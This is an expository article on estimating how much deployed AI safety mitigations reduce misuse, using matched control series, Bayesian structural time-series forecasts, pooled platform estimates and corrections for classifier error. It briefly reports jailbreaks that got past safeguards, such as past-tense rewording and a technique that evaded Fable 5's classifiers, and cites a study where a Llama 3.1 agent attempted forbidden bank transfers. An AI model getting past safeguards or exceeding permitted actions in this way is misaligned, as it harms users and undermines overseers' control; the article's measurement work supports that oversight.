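# Estimating whether a deployed AI safety mitigation reduced misuse, using matched control series and pooled estimates from many platforms

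## The question, and why a before-and-after comparison does not answer it

A deployed AI safety mitigation is a change that a developer makes to reduce misuse of an AI system in public use. It may be a filter that blocks certain requests, a warning, a limit on who gets access, or further safety training of the model. The developer often offers the system on several platforms. A platform here is anywhere misuse is counted separately, such as an app, a business customer's product, a country version, or a forum. If everyone on a platform gets the mitigation at once, there is no untreated group of users there to compare them with, so the developer has to estimate from records how much misuse it prevented.

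Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 is a recent case. It went on general release on 9 June 2026 with classifiers, small automated AI systems that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Flagged requests went to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt the model that got past the classifiers. The US government imposed export controls, and on 12 June Anthropic withdrew the model for everyone. It returned on 1 July with a new classifier, which *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases.

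The social media platform X restricted its chatbot Grok in January 2026, after an outcry over users who had it digitally undress women and children in photographs. *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes a block on editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, a block on generating such pictures where they are illegal, and a rule that only paying subscribers may create images.

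The 99% figure for Fable 5 comes from a test of a single technique. How far misuse fell depends on how many people were using that technique and what they did once it stopped working, which the test did not measure.

### What tests before release measure

Developers test mitigations mainly with refusal tests and red-teaming. A refusal test sends the model a fixed list of harmful requests and counts how many it declines. In red-teaming, skilled people try to break through the safeguards. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) ran a refusal test on four models that are now old. They rewrote exam questions on hazardous chemistry as requests an attacker might make. GPT-4o complied with half of them, and the other three models complied with under 15%.

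The number of misuse events on a platform can be written as a sum over kinds of harmful request, where each term is the number of attempts, nₖ, multiplied by the chance that an attempt succeeds, pₖ. A refusal test estimates pₖ for the requests on its list, in the wording its designers chose. It does not measure nₖ, which a mitigation also changes because some people give up, some rephrase and try again, and some go elsewhere.

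Retries alone can undo most of an apparent gain. Suppose a filter cuts the chance of success per try from 50% to 15%. Someone who stops after one refusal now succeeds 70% less often, but someone who makes ten independent tries still has an 80% chance of success, down from near-certainty. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reviewed tests in which sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half the time.

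The measured pₖ also depends on the design of the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between response formats, such as multiple choice and free text. Researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) got harmful requests past a model's safety training just by putting them in the past tense. The report calls the difference between test results and behaviour in real use the "evaluation gap". It describes the evidence on how well safeguards work in practice as limited, partly because of a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. Bengio and colleagues add that systematic data are hard to collect because models, safeguards and attackers all keep changing.

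Red-teaming comes closer to real misuse, but estimating misuse from its results still takes a lot of modelling. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), the red team's results show how many hours it takes to evade the safeguards. The developer then has to estimate, partly from expert surveys, how many hours a would-be attacker is willing to spend and how the chance of causing harm rises with those hours. The test requests must also represent what real attackers ask for, and safeguards may weaken after release as more adversaries turn up. The paper uses cautious assumptions to handle this uncertainty. That suits a developer deciding whether to release, but a deliberately pessimistic bound on risk is a poor estimate of how much misuse actually fell.

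Tests do have one advantage over records from real use, because a tester can send the same request to the system with and without the filter. A platform goes through each month only once, so its records from a month with the filter can't show how much misuse there would have been without it.

### The counterfactual and the log rate ratio

Suppose a developer introduces a misuse filter on five platforms, A to E, over four months. On Platform A, the misuse rate (recorded misuse events divided by a stated base) averages 40 per 100,000 conversations before the filter takes effect there (the pre-period) and 26 per 100,000 afterward (the post-period). The before-and-after ratio is 26/40, a drop of 35%.

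But misuse rates also change for reasons unrelated to the mitigation. A popular jailbreak (a technique for getting past safeguards) can fall out of use, students can leave for the summer, or an influx of ordinary new users can lower the share of conversations that involve misuse. News coverage and legal action can also have an effect. In the days before X announced its limits on Grok, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked the chatbot and the British regulator Ofcom announced an investigation. California's attorney general announced another on the same day as X's announcement. The nonprofit AI Forensics had just analysed over 20,000 Grok images and found people in "minimal attire" in more than half. If it had repeated the count in February and found fewer, nobody could have told from the two counts how much of the fall was due to X's new limits.

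Statisticians set the problem out in terms of potential outcomes. Let Yᵢ(1) be the misuse rate on platform i in the post-period with the mitigation, and Yᵢ(0) the rate on the same platform over the same months without it. The developer observes Yᵢ(1), which on Platform A is 26. Yᵢ(0) is the counterfactual, and nobody ever observes it. Anyone who compares before with after has put the pre-period rate, 40, in its place. The effect on platform i is the log rate ratio, the natural logarithm of the observed rate divided by the counterfactual rate:

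θᵢ = ln( Yᵢ(1) / Yᵢ(0) )

A negative value means less misuse than there would have been, and zero means no effect.

The developer estimates Yᵢ(0) from control series, which the filter did not affect and which moved with Platform A's misuse rate before the filter was introduced. Candidates include the misuse rates on platforms that do not have the filter yet. Suppose these series fell over the same months, and the developer estimates from them that Platform A's rate would have dropped to 32 without the filter. The estimated effect is then 26/32, a fall of about 19%.

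| Comparison on Platform A | Ratio | Change | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after: 26 against 40 | 0.65 | −35% | −0.43 |
| What would have happened anyway: 32 against 40 | 0.80 | −20% | −0.22 |
| Effect of the filter: 26 against 32 | 0.81 | −19% | −0.21 |

The logarithms add up (−0.22 and −0.21 make −0.43) while the percentages do not, which is one reason to work in logs. Logs are also symmetric for rises and falls, so a halving is −0.69 and a doubling is +0.69.

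A ratio suits misuse better than a difference because platforms start from different levels. Six fewer events per 100,000 conversations is a large improvement if the rate would otherwise have been 10, but a trivial one if it would have been 400. Vaccine researchers, who face a similar problem when a whole country starts vaccinating at once, also use ratios. *Evaluating the Impact of Meningococcal Vaccines With Synthetic Controls* defines a vaccine's impact as one minus the ratio of observed to counterfactual cases. By this definition, the mitigation's impact on Platform A would be 0.19. The study excludes the first year after each vaccine's introduction, when uptake was still changing. An analysis of a filter introduced gradually should likewise exclude the early period.

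A before-and-after comparison can also understate a mitigation's effect. If misuse would have risen from 40 to 50 but a filter held it at 40, the comparison shows no change, even though the filter reduced misuse by 20%. The estimate for Platform A depends on the counterfactual rate of 32 predicted from the control series. The same observed rate would imply a 28% reduction if the control series had given 36, and no effect if they had given 26. A usable estimate therefore needs a range that reflects how uncertain the counterfactual is.

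### One platform, the average platform, and misuse everywhere

"How much misuse did the filter prevent?" can mean at least three things, and the answers may lie far apart.

The effect on misuse at one platform is θᵢ. For Platform A it is −0.21, and this value applies only to that platform.

A developer deciding whether to bring the filter to a sixth platform wants to know the average effect across platforms. Analysts estimate it by pooling, which means taking a weighted average of the separate platform effects. The true effects may well vary between platforms, which statisticians call heterogeneity, and then the average may not fit any single platform well.

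The effect on total misuse counts every event, including those on platforms without the filter, on rival systems and on models run on personal computers. One reason it differs from the average effect across platforms is that a simple average gives each platform equal weight, whatever its size. If a filter cuts misuse from 100 events to 50 on a small platform and from 10,000 to 9,500 on a large one, the simple average of the two log rate ratios is −0.37, which corresponds to a 31% fall. But total misuse on the two platforms falls from 10,100 events to 9,550, or about 5%.

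The other reason is displacement, misuse that moves to another platform instead of stopping. If Platform A carries 10 million conversations in the post-period, its 26 events per 100,000 come to 2,600, which is 600 fewer than the 3,200 without the filter. If 200 of those 600 move to another company's chatbot, the total across all platforms falls by only 400, though the 19% reduction is still correct for Platform A.

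In a parallel case from public health, *Incorporating Information on Control Diseases Across Space and Time* (Shioda, Cai and colleagues, 2021) describes the population-level impact of a vaccine as a combination of its direct effects, its indirect effects and its uptake. A vaccine's indirect effects mostly help, since vaccinated people infect fewer others, but a mitigation's indirect effects can easily make misuse worse.

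### The method and its premises

The method has two stages. In the first, the analyst takes each platform that received the mitigation and looks for control series that moved with its misuse rate before the mitigation began. The analyst then fits a Bayesian structural time-series model (BSTS) to the pre-period and uses it to forecast the counterfactual, the misuse rate the platform would have had without the mitigation. The model combines a trend, a seasonal pattern and a regression on the control series. Its forecast is a probability distribution, so each platform's estimated effect, a log rate ratio, has a measure of uncertainty. In the second stage, the analyst pools the platform estimates by meta-regression, which regresses the estimated effects on platform characteristics and gives more weight to precise estimates. The forecasting stage comes from *Inferring Causal Impact Using Bayesian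 Structural Time-Series Models* (Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues, 2015), which estimated how many clicks an advertising campaign had added. The pooling stage comes from *Extending Bayesian structural time-series estimates of causal impact to many-household conservation initiatives* (Schmitt, Tull and Atwater, 2017), which combined estimates for households that had removed their lawns to conserve water.

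The calculation always yields a number, but that number is the effect of the mitigation only if certain premises hold, and the software cannot supply them. Brodersen and Hauser (2025), in *An R package for causal inference using Bayesian structural time-series models*, warn users that the method assumes the intervention did not affect the control series and the relation between the series stayed the same. *Impact of Pneumococcal Conjugate Vaccines on Pneumonia Hospitalizations*, a Brazilian evaluation by a similar method, lists the same two as its major assumptions. Evaluating a mitigation on several platforms requires six premises. Even if all six hold, they support only estimates of the effects on single platforms and the average of those effects. Estimating the effect on total misuse also requires evidence about displacement.

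1. **A stable measure.** A recorded misuse event means the same thing before and after the mitigation. In August 2026 a retrained classifier cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model by about 85% in testing, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The aim was to stop flagging harmless questions. Anyone who used those handovers as a count of misuse would have seen a spectacular and meaningless improvement.

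2. **Unaffected controls.** The mitigation leaves the control series alone. If the filter on Platform A also discourages people on a control platform, the forecast comes out too low and the analyst understates the effect. If people move from Platform A to the control platform, the forecast comes out too high and the analyst overstates it.

3. **A stable relation between the series.** Whatever tied Platform A's rate to the control series in the pre-period would have gone on doing so in the post-period without the mitigation. The pre-period also has to be long enough to reveal the relation. Fable 5 had been out for three days when Anthropic withdrew it.

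4. **A rollout date unrelated to coming changes in misuse.** Developers often act because misuse has just jumped, as X did with Grok, and a jump may subside without help. Brodersen and colleagues consider their method safe from this sort of problem when one can assume that chance picked the treated market. A randomised holdout, a randomly chosen group that goes without the mitigation for a time, would provide that by design.

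5. **No other change at the same time.** When Fable 5 came back with its new classifier, subscribers could at first spend up to half of their weekly usage limits on it, and after 7 July they needed usage credits. A change in price or access can alter who uses a model and for what, and the forecast has no means of separating that from the work of the classifier.

6. **Errors that platforms do not share.** Pooling gains precision because mistakes on separate platforms tend to cancel. If each of five estimates has a standard error of 0.10 and the errors are independent, an equally weighted average has a standard error of about 0.045. If one event, such as a new model release, throws all five forecasts off by the same amount, nothing cancels and the standard error stays at 0.10. An analyst who assumes independence will then report a range less than half as wide as it should be.

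## What a misuse rate measures, and how a mitigation can change the measurement

The forecasting model takes a series of misuse rates as given. To produce that series, somebody has to decide what counts as misuse and find it among millions of conversations, usually with a classifier. A mitigation can change what the classifier finds without changing how much people misuse the system.

### Attempts, completions and harm

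An attempt is a request for something the developer forbids, and it becomes a completion if the system provides it. A completion does not always lead to harm in the world. Someone who gets working instructions for a weapon may never build it, but a sexualised image of a real person harms that person as soon as a chatbot posts it in public.

A filter can reduce completions while attempts go up. Suppose 100 people on Platform A each want one forbidden answer and will try up to five times, stopping if they succeed. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the expected number of tries per person is (1 − (1 − p)⁵)/p. As in the earlier example of retries, the filter cuts p from 50% to 15%.

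| Per 100 people | Without the filter | With the filter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt | 50% | 15% | −70% |
| Attempts | 194 | 371 | +91% |
| Completions | 97 | 56 | −43% |

An analyst who counted forbidden requests would conclude that the filter had nearly doubled misuse. Completions are a better measure for judging a mitigation than attempts, which are worth recording separately as a sign of how persistent people are.

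How many people retry after a block has to be measured. *RAW* (2026), a study of real chat logs, includes a user who submitted the same jailbreak prompt word for word in two conversations, abandoned the one where the model refused and continued the one where it answered. But a block can also deter people. In 2022 and 2023, Pornhub showed a warning and a chatbot to people searching for child sexual abuse imagery. The IWF, a British charity that works against such imagery, reports that most sessions that triggered the warning did not appear to include another such search, and that total searches fell.

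Counts of attempted and completed misuse can also differ widely when AI agents act on their own. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave older open models control of a simulated bank with a limit on transfers. In one set of tasks, Llama 3.1 attempted forbidden transfers in 82% of cases when the bank blocked them, and completed violations in 41% when the bank let them through. The misuser was the model rather than a customer. A bank that logged only completed transfers would have seen only the 41% figure.

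### Choosing the base

The same misuse events give very different rates depending on the denominator. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, sampled about 2 million public conversations with Grok on X. They confirmed 1,526 in which a user asked for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok produced it. These were 3.05% of the conversations with a generated image that they could analyse, but about 0.07% of all sampled conversations. They involved 839 users, or 4.2% of those who asked for an image.

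The same mitigation would change these rates by different amounts. Nine users accounted for 309 of the 1,526 cases. If X had banned those nine and nobody had replaced them, the number of cases would have fallen by 20% and the number of users involved by 1%.

The base should also be something the mitigation doesn't change. Suppose a rule that only subscribers may create images cuts both harmful and harmless image requests by 80%. The number of harmful images falls by 80%, but the rate per image conversation stays the same because the number of image conversations falls by the same proportion. The rate per conversation of any kind would fall, provided that people kept using the chatbot for other things.

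When misuse is counted by conversation, a blocked user may be counted several times by opening new conversations to try again. Counting by session, an unbroken stretch of activity by one user, combines those retries into one unit. A rate per user depends on the length of the period, because someone who misuses the system once a month counts in every monthly figure but in only about one in four weekly figures. The choice of unit can change the rate substantially. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

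Counts of banned accounts are published without the number of active accounts, so readers cannot turn them into rates. Anthropic reported 1.1 million banned accounts on its Transparency Hub for the second half of 2024, and its August 2025 update gave 690,000 for the following six months. The January 2026 update gave 1.45 million and the July 2026 update 11.4 million, a nearly eightfold rise in half a year. Even as rates, these figures would mostly measure enforcement. A better detector raises the count, and so does a banned user who keeps opening new accounts. The 2026 figures also include bans for breaching the terms of service and the rules on supported regions, which need not involve misuse in the sense used here. In the latest period, Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans against 398,000 appeals (11%), up from 3% in the previous period, so the share of mistaken bans may have changed too.

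### From flags to a misuse rate

Suppose that a classifier flags a share TPR (the true positive rate) of the conversations that contain misuse, and a share FPR (the false positive rate) of those that don't. If the true misuse rate is p, then

flagged = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p)

Suppose the classifier on Platform A catches 80% of misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. At a true misuse rate of 40 per 100,000 conversations, it flags 132 conversations, of which 32 are misuse and about 100 are harmless. If the true rate drops to 20, it flags 16 cases of misuse and about the same 100 harmless conversations, for a total of 116. Misuse has halved, but flags have fallen by only 12%, which gives a log rate ratio of −0.13 instead of −0.69. If Platform A's observed 26 and counterfactual 32 were true rates, the filter would have reduced misuse by 19%, but flags would have fallen by just under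 4%.

The difference between two rates suffers much less than the ratio. As *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a study of AI in drug discovery, shows, the false positive term cancels on subtraction if the error rates are the same in both samples. The difference then shrinks only by the factor TPR − FPR, so the true fall of 20 appears as 16. Nothing cancels on division, and anyone who works with log rate ratios therefore has to remove the false positives first. Solving the equation for p gives

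p = (flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, named after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) uses it to correct the results of an AI judge that looks for authoritarian views in model answers. The paper resamples its hand-labelled data along with the answers, so that uncertainty about TPR and FPR widens the final range.

For rare events, the correction is very sensitive to FPR. With 132 flags per 100,000 conversations, an assumed FPR of 0.10% gives the true rate of 40. The estimate is 65 if FPR is assumed to be 0.08%, 15 at 0.12%, and below zero at 0.14%. Measuring FPR with a standard error of 0.01 percentage points would require labeling about 100,000 harmless conversations, and the estimate of p would still have a standard error of more than 12 per 100,000. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a model to search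 police crash reports, concluded that when only about one report in a thousand is a real case, the corrected count is meaningless unless the false positive rate is almost zero. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports that an initial search had picked out, about 78% of which were real cases.

A developer can do something similar by having people review the flags. The share they confirm is the classifier's precision, and

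p = flagged × precision / TPR

On Platform A, the precision is 32/132, or 24%. Reviewing 2,000 flags would estimate it with a standard error of about 4% of its value, and would take a fiftieth of the labelling needed to review 100,000 conversations. TPR remains hard to measure, because the eight missed cases per 100,000 conversations are scattered among the almost 100,000 that were not flagged. But the filter's effect is a ratio of two rates, so TPR cancels if it is the same in both.

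### How the Grok study went from flags to prevalence

Fontana and colleagues used this kind of review. From 19 February to 27 March 2026, they used ten accounts they controlled to check Grok's public replies at random times. Of the 2,039,067 conversations they collected, 51,477 contained an image that Grok had made, and the images in 50,041 of those were still retrievable. They used an open model, Qwen3.5, to classify whether the user had asked for sexualised imagery of a real person and whether Grok had complied. It labelled 2,643 conversations as meeting both criteria, which would be a prevalence of 5.3%. One annotator then checked these by hand and confirmed 1,526, a precision of 58%, which lowers the prevalence to 3.05%. In 57 of the confirmed cases, users presented themselves as the person in the picture, and excluding those gives 2.94%.

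The range from 2.94% to 3.05% reflects a choice about 57 requests. It is not a margin of error, and the real uncertainty is larger.

Some of the error in the measured rate comes from missed cases. The three researchers labelled 200 conversations, half flagged and half not, to validate the model. It caught about 98% of the real cases in this sample, on both questions. Fontana and colleagues infer that it missed few cases overall, but half of the sample was flagged, compared with 5% of actual traffic. If one of the 100 unflagged conversations in the sample was a real case, the same rate across all 47,398 unflagged conversations would mean about 470 missed cases and a prevalence near 4%.

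The unretrievable images also make the prevalence estimate less certain. Users may have deleted them or X may have removed them, and harmful images seem more likely than others to disappear in these ways. The prevalence among all 51,477 conversations is 2.96% if none of the 1,436 missing ones was a case, and 5.75% if all of them were. A developer can avoid this problem by storing its sample on the day it draws it.

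All of these conversations took place after X restricted Grok in January, so the study has no earlier rate to compare with the one it measured.

### When the detector changes on the rollout date

Every correction above assumes that the analyst knows the error rates. Suppose misuse on Platform A stays at 40 per 100,000, but the developer retrains its detector on the day the filter launches, and FPR falls from 0.10% to 0.05%. Flags drop from 132 to 82, which looks like a 38% reduction in misuse. If the developer puts the new detector on the control platforms on the same day, their flags drop too and the error partly cancels. Otherwise, the estimated effect of the filter includes the whole drop. OpenAI says its future measurements of sensitive conversations may not be directly comparable with past ones because its tools evolve.

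The problem is worse when the detector is the mitigation. A new filter creates a log of blocked requests where none existed before, but the number of blocks is a poor substitute for the misuse rate because it rises when people retry and omits whatever the filter fails to recognise. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, point out that harmful material a safety classifier misses looks like ordinary passed traffic and doesn't change the block count. When they tested an existing classifier, Llama-Guard-3, on ten categories of harmful material, it missed between about 10% and 41%, depending on the category.

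A developer might instead run the filter's classifier over the conversations that got through. Say there are 40 misuse attempts per 100,000 conversations, all of which would have succeeded before the filter. The filter blocks 32 and misses eight, and the same classifier will miss those eight again. Recorded misuse therefore falls to zero, although the true reduction is 80%, and no formula can recover the true figure from that zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that monitor transaction agents, one judge flagged nothing in a batch that contained defects, and the study reports that reweighting cannot recover the true rate when there is no signal.

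### A frozen grader and human labels from both periods

One remedy is to label conversations with a separate grader model that is used only for measurement. The developer freezes the model version, the prompt and the written definition of misuse, then runs this same grader on stored conversations from before and after the rollout, on both treated and control platforms.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates every day what share of views went to content that breaks its rules. The labels never trigger enforcement, and the LLM that assigns them is independent of the models that do. The team keeps the same version of the LLM where it can, relabels old content when definitions change, and sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers.

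Even a frozen grader can mismeasure misuse, because the filter may change what misuse looks like. People trying to get past the filter use euphemisms or spread a request over several messages, and the grader may miss these requests too. Suppose the true rate is still 40 after the rollout, but the frozen grader now catches 50% of cases instead of 80%. It flags 20 real cases and 100 harmless conversations, for a total of 120, down from 132 before the rollout.

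Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, derives the bias this causes. Let δ be the average human label minus the average grader label. On Platform A, δ is 40 − 132 = −92 per 100,000 before the rollout and 40 − 120 = −80 after it. An analyst who estimates a single correction from all the labelled conversations adds the same number to both periods, so the correction cancels in the difference and the spurious fall of 12 remains. Mozer shows that the bias always equals the first δ minus the second, here −92 + 80 = −12, however many conversations people label. A separate correction for each period removes the bias, since 132 − 92 and 120 − 80 both equal 40. Mozer's setting is a randomised experiment with a correction for each arm, but the arithmetic is the same for two periods.

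The developer needs human labels for conversations from before and after the rollout. Reviewers' standards can also drift, so it is sensible to mix the old and new conversations and hide their dates.

At a misuse rate of 40 per 100,000, a reviewer labelling a random sample would read an average of 2,500 conversations to find one case. Pinterest instead samples items with a high risk score more often, then weights each item by the inverse of its chance of selection. A conversation that was ten times more likely than another to enter the sample counts a tenth as much. For the same number of labels, this raised the share of violations in Pinterest's samples by a factor of 6 to 11. Conversations with low scores must still have some chance of selection, or the sample will contain none of the misuse that the risk score misses.

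### Rare events and empty weeks

Even with a perfect detector, a rate based on few events is noisy. Suppose Platform E, a small business product, has 5,000 conversations a week and the same true misuse rate as Platform A, 40 per 100,000. It would average two misuse events a week. If events occur independently, 14% of weeks will have none. If the filter halves the rate, that share rises to 37%. Runs of weeks with no events can therefore occur whether or not the rate has changed.

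An analysis in logs can't use weeks with a count of zero as they are, because zero has no logarithm. Some analysts add a small number to every count, but the result can depend on the number they choose. Adding 0.5 instead of 0.1 raises the natural logarithm of an empty week by 1.6, more than twice the change from a true halving. Dropping the empty weeks is worse, since they have the least misuse. A model designed for counts can handle zeros directly.

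Misuse events are usually not independent either, because a few people cause many of them. In the Grok study, 170 users with more than one case accounted for 857 of the 1,526 cases. If users come and go independently, the variance of the total is roughly the sum of the squares of the counts per user. From the figures Fontana and colleagues give, that sum is at least 13,100, whereas independent events would have a variance of 1,526, so the standard error is almost three times as large. The 95% range around their 3.05% would then run from about 2.6% to 3.5%, without allowing for labelling errors. This concentration of cases among a few users may also help explain why the daily share went as high as 6%.

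Analysts usually reduce noise by combining weeks into longer blocks. The standard error of the logarithm of a rate is about one divided by the square root of the number of events, again assuming independence. For Platform E, that is 0.71 for one week and 0.35 for a four-week block, and almost no blocks have zero events. But a year of pre-period data shrinks from 52 points to 13, from which the analyst has to estimate the trend, the seasonal pattern and the relation to the control series. If the filter starts halfway through a block, that block shows about half the effect, and the analyst has to discard it or model the mixture. Four-week averages also hide a jailbreak that circulated for one week on several platforms, which would have been good evidence that their misuse rates move together.

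Combining periods also improves precision less when errors in neighbouring periods are correlated. If daily errors are independent, a seven-day average has a standard error 2.6 times smaller than that of a single day. Dobi and colleagues show that correlation multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + 2Σ(1 − ℓ/7)ρ_ℓ, where ρ_ℓ is the correlation between days ℓ apart and the sum runs from one to six. If the correlation is 0.5 for adjacent days and halves with each further day, this factor is 2.4, and the average's standard error is only 1.7 times smaller than that of a single day.

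## Choosing matched control series

The counterfactual for Platform A can only be as reliable as its control series. A good control series responds to the same causes as Platform A's misuse rate but is unaffected by the filter. These requirements often conflict, because the platforms most like A are also the ones its blocked users are most likely to move to.

Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, describes the shared causes with a model. With a single shared cause, the misuse rate on platform j in week t without the filter would be

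Yⱼₜ(0) = δₜ + λₜμⱼ + εⱼₜ

Here δₜ is movement common to all platforms, λₜ is the strength of the cause in week t (for example, how widely a jailbreak is circulating), μⱼ is how strongly platform j responds to it, and εⱼₜ is chance variation on that platform alone. If a weighted average of controls has the same μ as Platform A, it will rise and fall with A however λ changes. Analysts can't observe μ, so they infer it from how the series moved together in the pre-period.

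Abadie advises analysts to leave out any control that received a similar intervention, may have been indirectly affected by the treated unit's intervention, had a large shock of its own, or is very unlike the treated unit. *On the Assumptions of Synthetic Control Methods* (2021) tested the last of these rules on simulated data with five controls and 20 periods. The error in the counterfactual rose sharply once the units differed in more than five underlying causes.

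### Candidates for an AI developer

| Candidate | What it controls for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms without the filter yet | Model updates, jailbreaks and news that reach every platform | Events on Platform A alone |
| Other kinds of misuse on Platform A | The platform's growth, outages and user mix | Events specific to one kind of misuse, such as a new jailbreak for chemistry questions |
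| Countries or languages without the filter | Product changes and worldwide trends | National news, laws and school terms |
| Outside series, such as search interest | Public interest in a topic, and seasons | Changes inside the product, including changes to the detector |

Platforms still waiting for the filter are usually the best controls, since they run the same model and attract the same jailbreaks, but each rollout removes one. If the filter reaches Platforms A through E in order, one month apart, A has none of these controls left after four months, and E has none at any point after its own rollout. If the developer publishes the schedule and people on Platform E change their habits before the filter arrives, E stops being a clean control on the day of the announcement.

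Another kind of misuse on the same platform can serve as a control if the filter doesn't target it. De Vocht, Heron and colleagues (2016), in *Testing the impact of local alcohol licencing policies on reported crime rates*, compared 284 English local authorities by how strictly they licensed alcohol sales. From 2009 to 2013, alcohol-related violent crime fell from 6.1 to 4.9 per 1,000 people in the strictest areas and from 3.9 to 3.3 in areas without an active policy. The researchers chose financial fraud in advance as a "control crime" that drinking does not cause, and report that it did not follow this pattern. But their fitted model for fraud does have a steeper initial fall in the strictest areas, so the control result is less clear than they suggest. The fraud series also ends in 2012, because the police then changed how they reported fraud.

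Burglary, shoplifting, and weapons and drug offences did follow the pattern up to 2012, though drinking causes few of them. Stricter licensing may have reduced these crimes too, which would make them contaminated controls. Or something else may have been reducing crime in those areas, in which case they are good controls and licensing had a smaller effect than it seemed to. The crime figures fit both explanations. A developer whose filter targets weapons requests has the same problem if fraud requests fall at the same time. It helps to know how the mitigation works, because if the developer also bans the accounts of people who trigger the filter, every kind of misuse those people engaged in will fall.

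Outside series are useful as controls because one developer's actions rarely affect them. Brodersen and colleagues tested such controls on an advertising campaign that ran in 95 of 190 American market areas, chosen at random. Their model estimated that the campaign raised clicks by 22% (95% interval 13% to 30%) when it used the other areas as controls, and by 21% (12% to 30%) when it used only Google search volumes for terms related to the advertiser's industry. A conventional analysis of the experiment gave a similar number of extra clicks, with a much narrower interval of 19% to 22%. However, the search volumes did not show a spike in clicks that occurred in both treated and untreated areas two weeks before the campaign.

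This is encouraging, but chatbot misuse probably follows any search term less closely than an advertiser's clicks follow public interest in its industry. Searches for a model's name together with "jailbreak" might track misuse better. But a new filter could lead people to search for ways around it, and the mitigation would then raise the control series.

*Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) proposes a statistical screen for contaminated controls. The analyst forecasts each control from its own pre-period data and flags any that depart from the forecast after the intervention. A departure means that the intervention reached the control or conditions changed. The second possibility is a serious problem for misuse data. If a new jailbreak spreads to every platform after the rollout, even controls the intervention never reached will depart from their forecasts,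 and an analyst who drops them will attribute the jailbreak's effect to the mitigation. The screen is therefore better for deciding which controls to investigate than which to drop.

### Distances and the shortlist

Matching begins by measuring the distance between each candidate and the treated series over the pre-period. *MarketMatching Package Vignette* (Larsen, 2024), a guide to free software that combines matching with a BSTS model, discusses three measures. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of squared weekly differences. Correlation measures whether two series rise and fall in the same weeks, regardless of their size. Dynamic time warping can pair a week in one series with a nearby week in the other, as long as the order stays the same, and uses the pairing with the smallest total distance.

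Suppose that over six weeks Platform A's misuse rate was 40, 40, 60, 40, 40 and 40, and that a jailbreak circulated in the third week. The table compares three candidate control series, allowing time warping to shift a series by up to one week.

| Candidate | Weekly rates | Euclidean distance | Correlation | Time-warped distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same spike, a week later | 40, 40, 40, 60, 40, 40 | 28 | −0.20 | 0 |
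| Same spike, twice the level | 80, 80, 120, 80, 80, 80 | 108 | 1.00 | 108 |
| No spike | 43, 43, 43, 43, 43, 43 | 18 | undefined | 18 |

Among three candidate controls, Euclidean distance selects a flat series, which is useless for predicting the effect of a jailbreak. Correlation selects a platform with twice the treated platform's misuse rate, and time warping selects one with a late spike.

Larsen prefers time warping, arguing that an occasional shift in timing should not rule out a good control. But the regression in a BSTS model compares the same week in every series, and Brodersen and colleagues' model does not search for lags. If a control is always a week late, the analyst can shift it by a week before fitting. If its delay varies, it will contribute little to the forecast, even if its time-warped distance is small. The platform with twice the rate does not need adjusting, because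 the regression can give it a weight of one half.

The analyst then keeps the closest few candidates. In Larsen's example, which uses the 2014 temperatures of 20 cities, the software picks Boston, New York, London, Stuttgart and Zurich as controls for Copenhagen. From January to September, the model's average error was 4%. Larsen then estimated the effect of an imaginary intervention on 2 October at −10%, with a 95% interval from −24% to +7%. The interval rightly includes zero, but the model had been fitted without data from any earlier autumn, and its forecast missed by much more than its error in the matching period would suggest.

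A BSTS can select controls automatically, so a shortlist is optional. Larsen recommends making one when there are many candidates, partly because people find it easier to trust controls that visibly resemble the treated series. *ClusterSC* (2025) groups the candidates by similarity and uses only a subset as controls. In its tests on units that had received no intervention, this reduced the error for more than half of those units in nearly every setting.

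Close matches can also arise by chance. If a developer compares 12 weeks of Platform A's misuse rate with 500 unrelated series, about three will have a correlation of 0.7 or more, even if each series is pure noise from week to week. If the series have trends, there will be many more. With 52 weeks of data, noise series almost never match this closely. Abadie suggests choosing the controls on the earlier part of the pre-period and checking their predictions on the later part.

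The control series must also be complete. The software described in *An R package for causal inference using Bayesian structural time-series models* accepts gaps in the treated series but not in the controls, so a control platform that lost a week of logs needs an estimate for that week or must be excluded.

### Convex and unrestricted weights

Samartsidis, Seaman and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the causal effect of binary interventions from observational panel data*, point out that most of the common methods predict the counterfactual as a baseline plus a weighted sum of the controls:

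Ŷₜ(0) = αₜ + Σⱼ wⱼXⱼₜ

Xⱼₜ is the value of control j in week t. The methods differ in the baselines α and weights w that they allow.

| Method | Baseline | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | Constant: the average pre-period gap | Equal |
| Synthetic control | Zero | Zero or more, adding up to one |
| Regression | Constant | Any |
| BSTS | Changes over time | Any, with a prior that favours using few controls |

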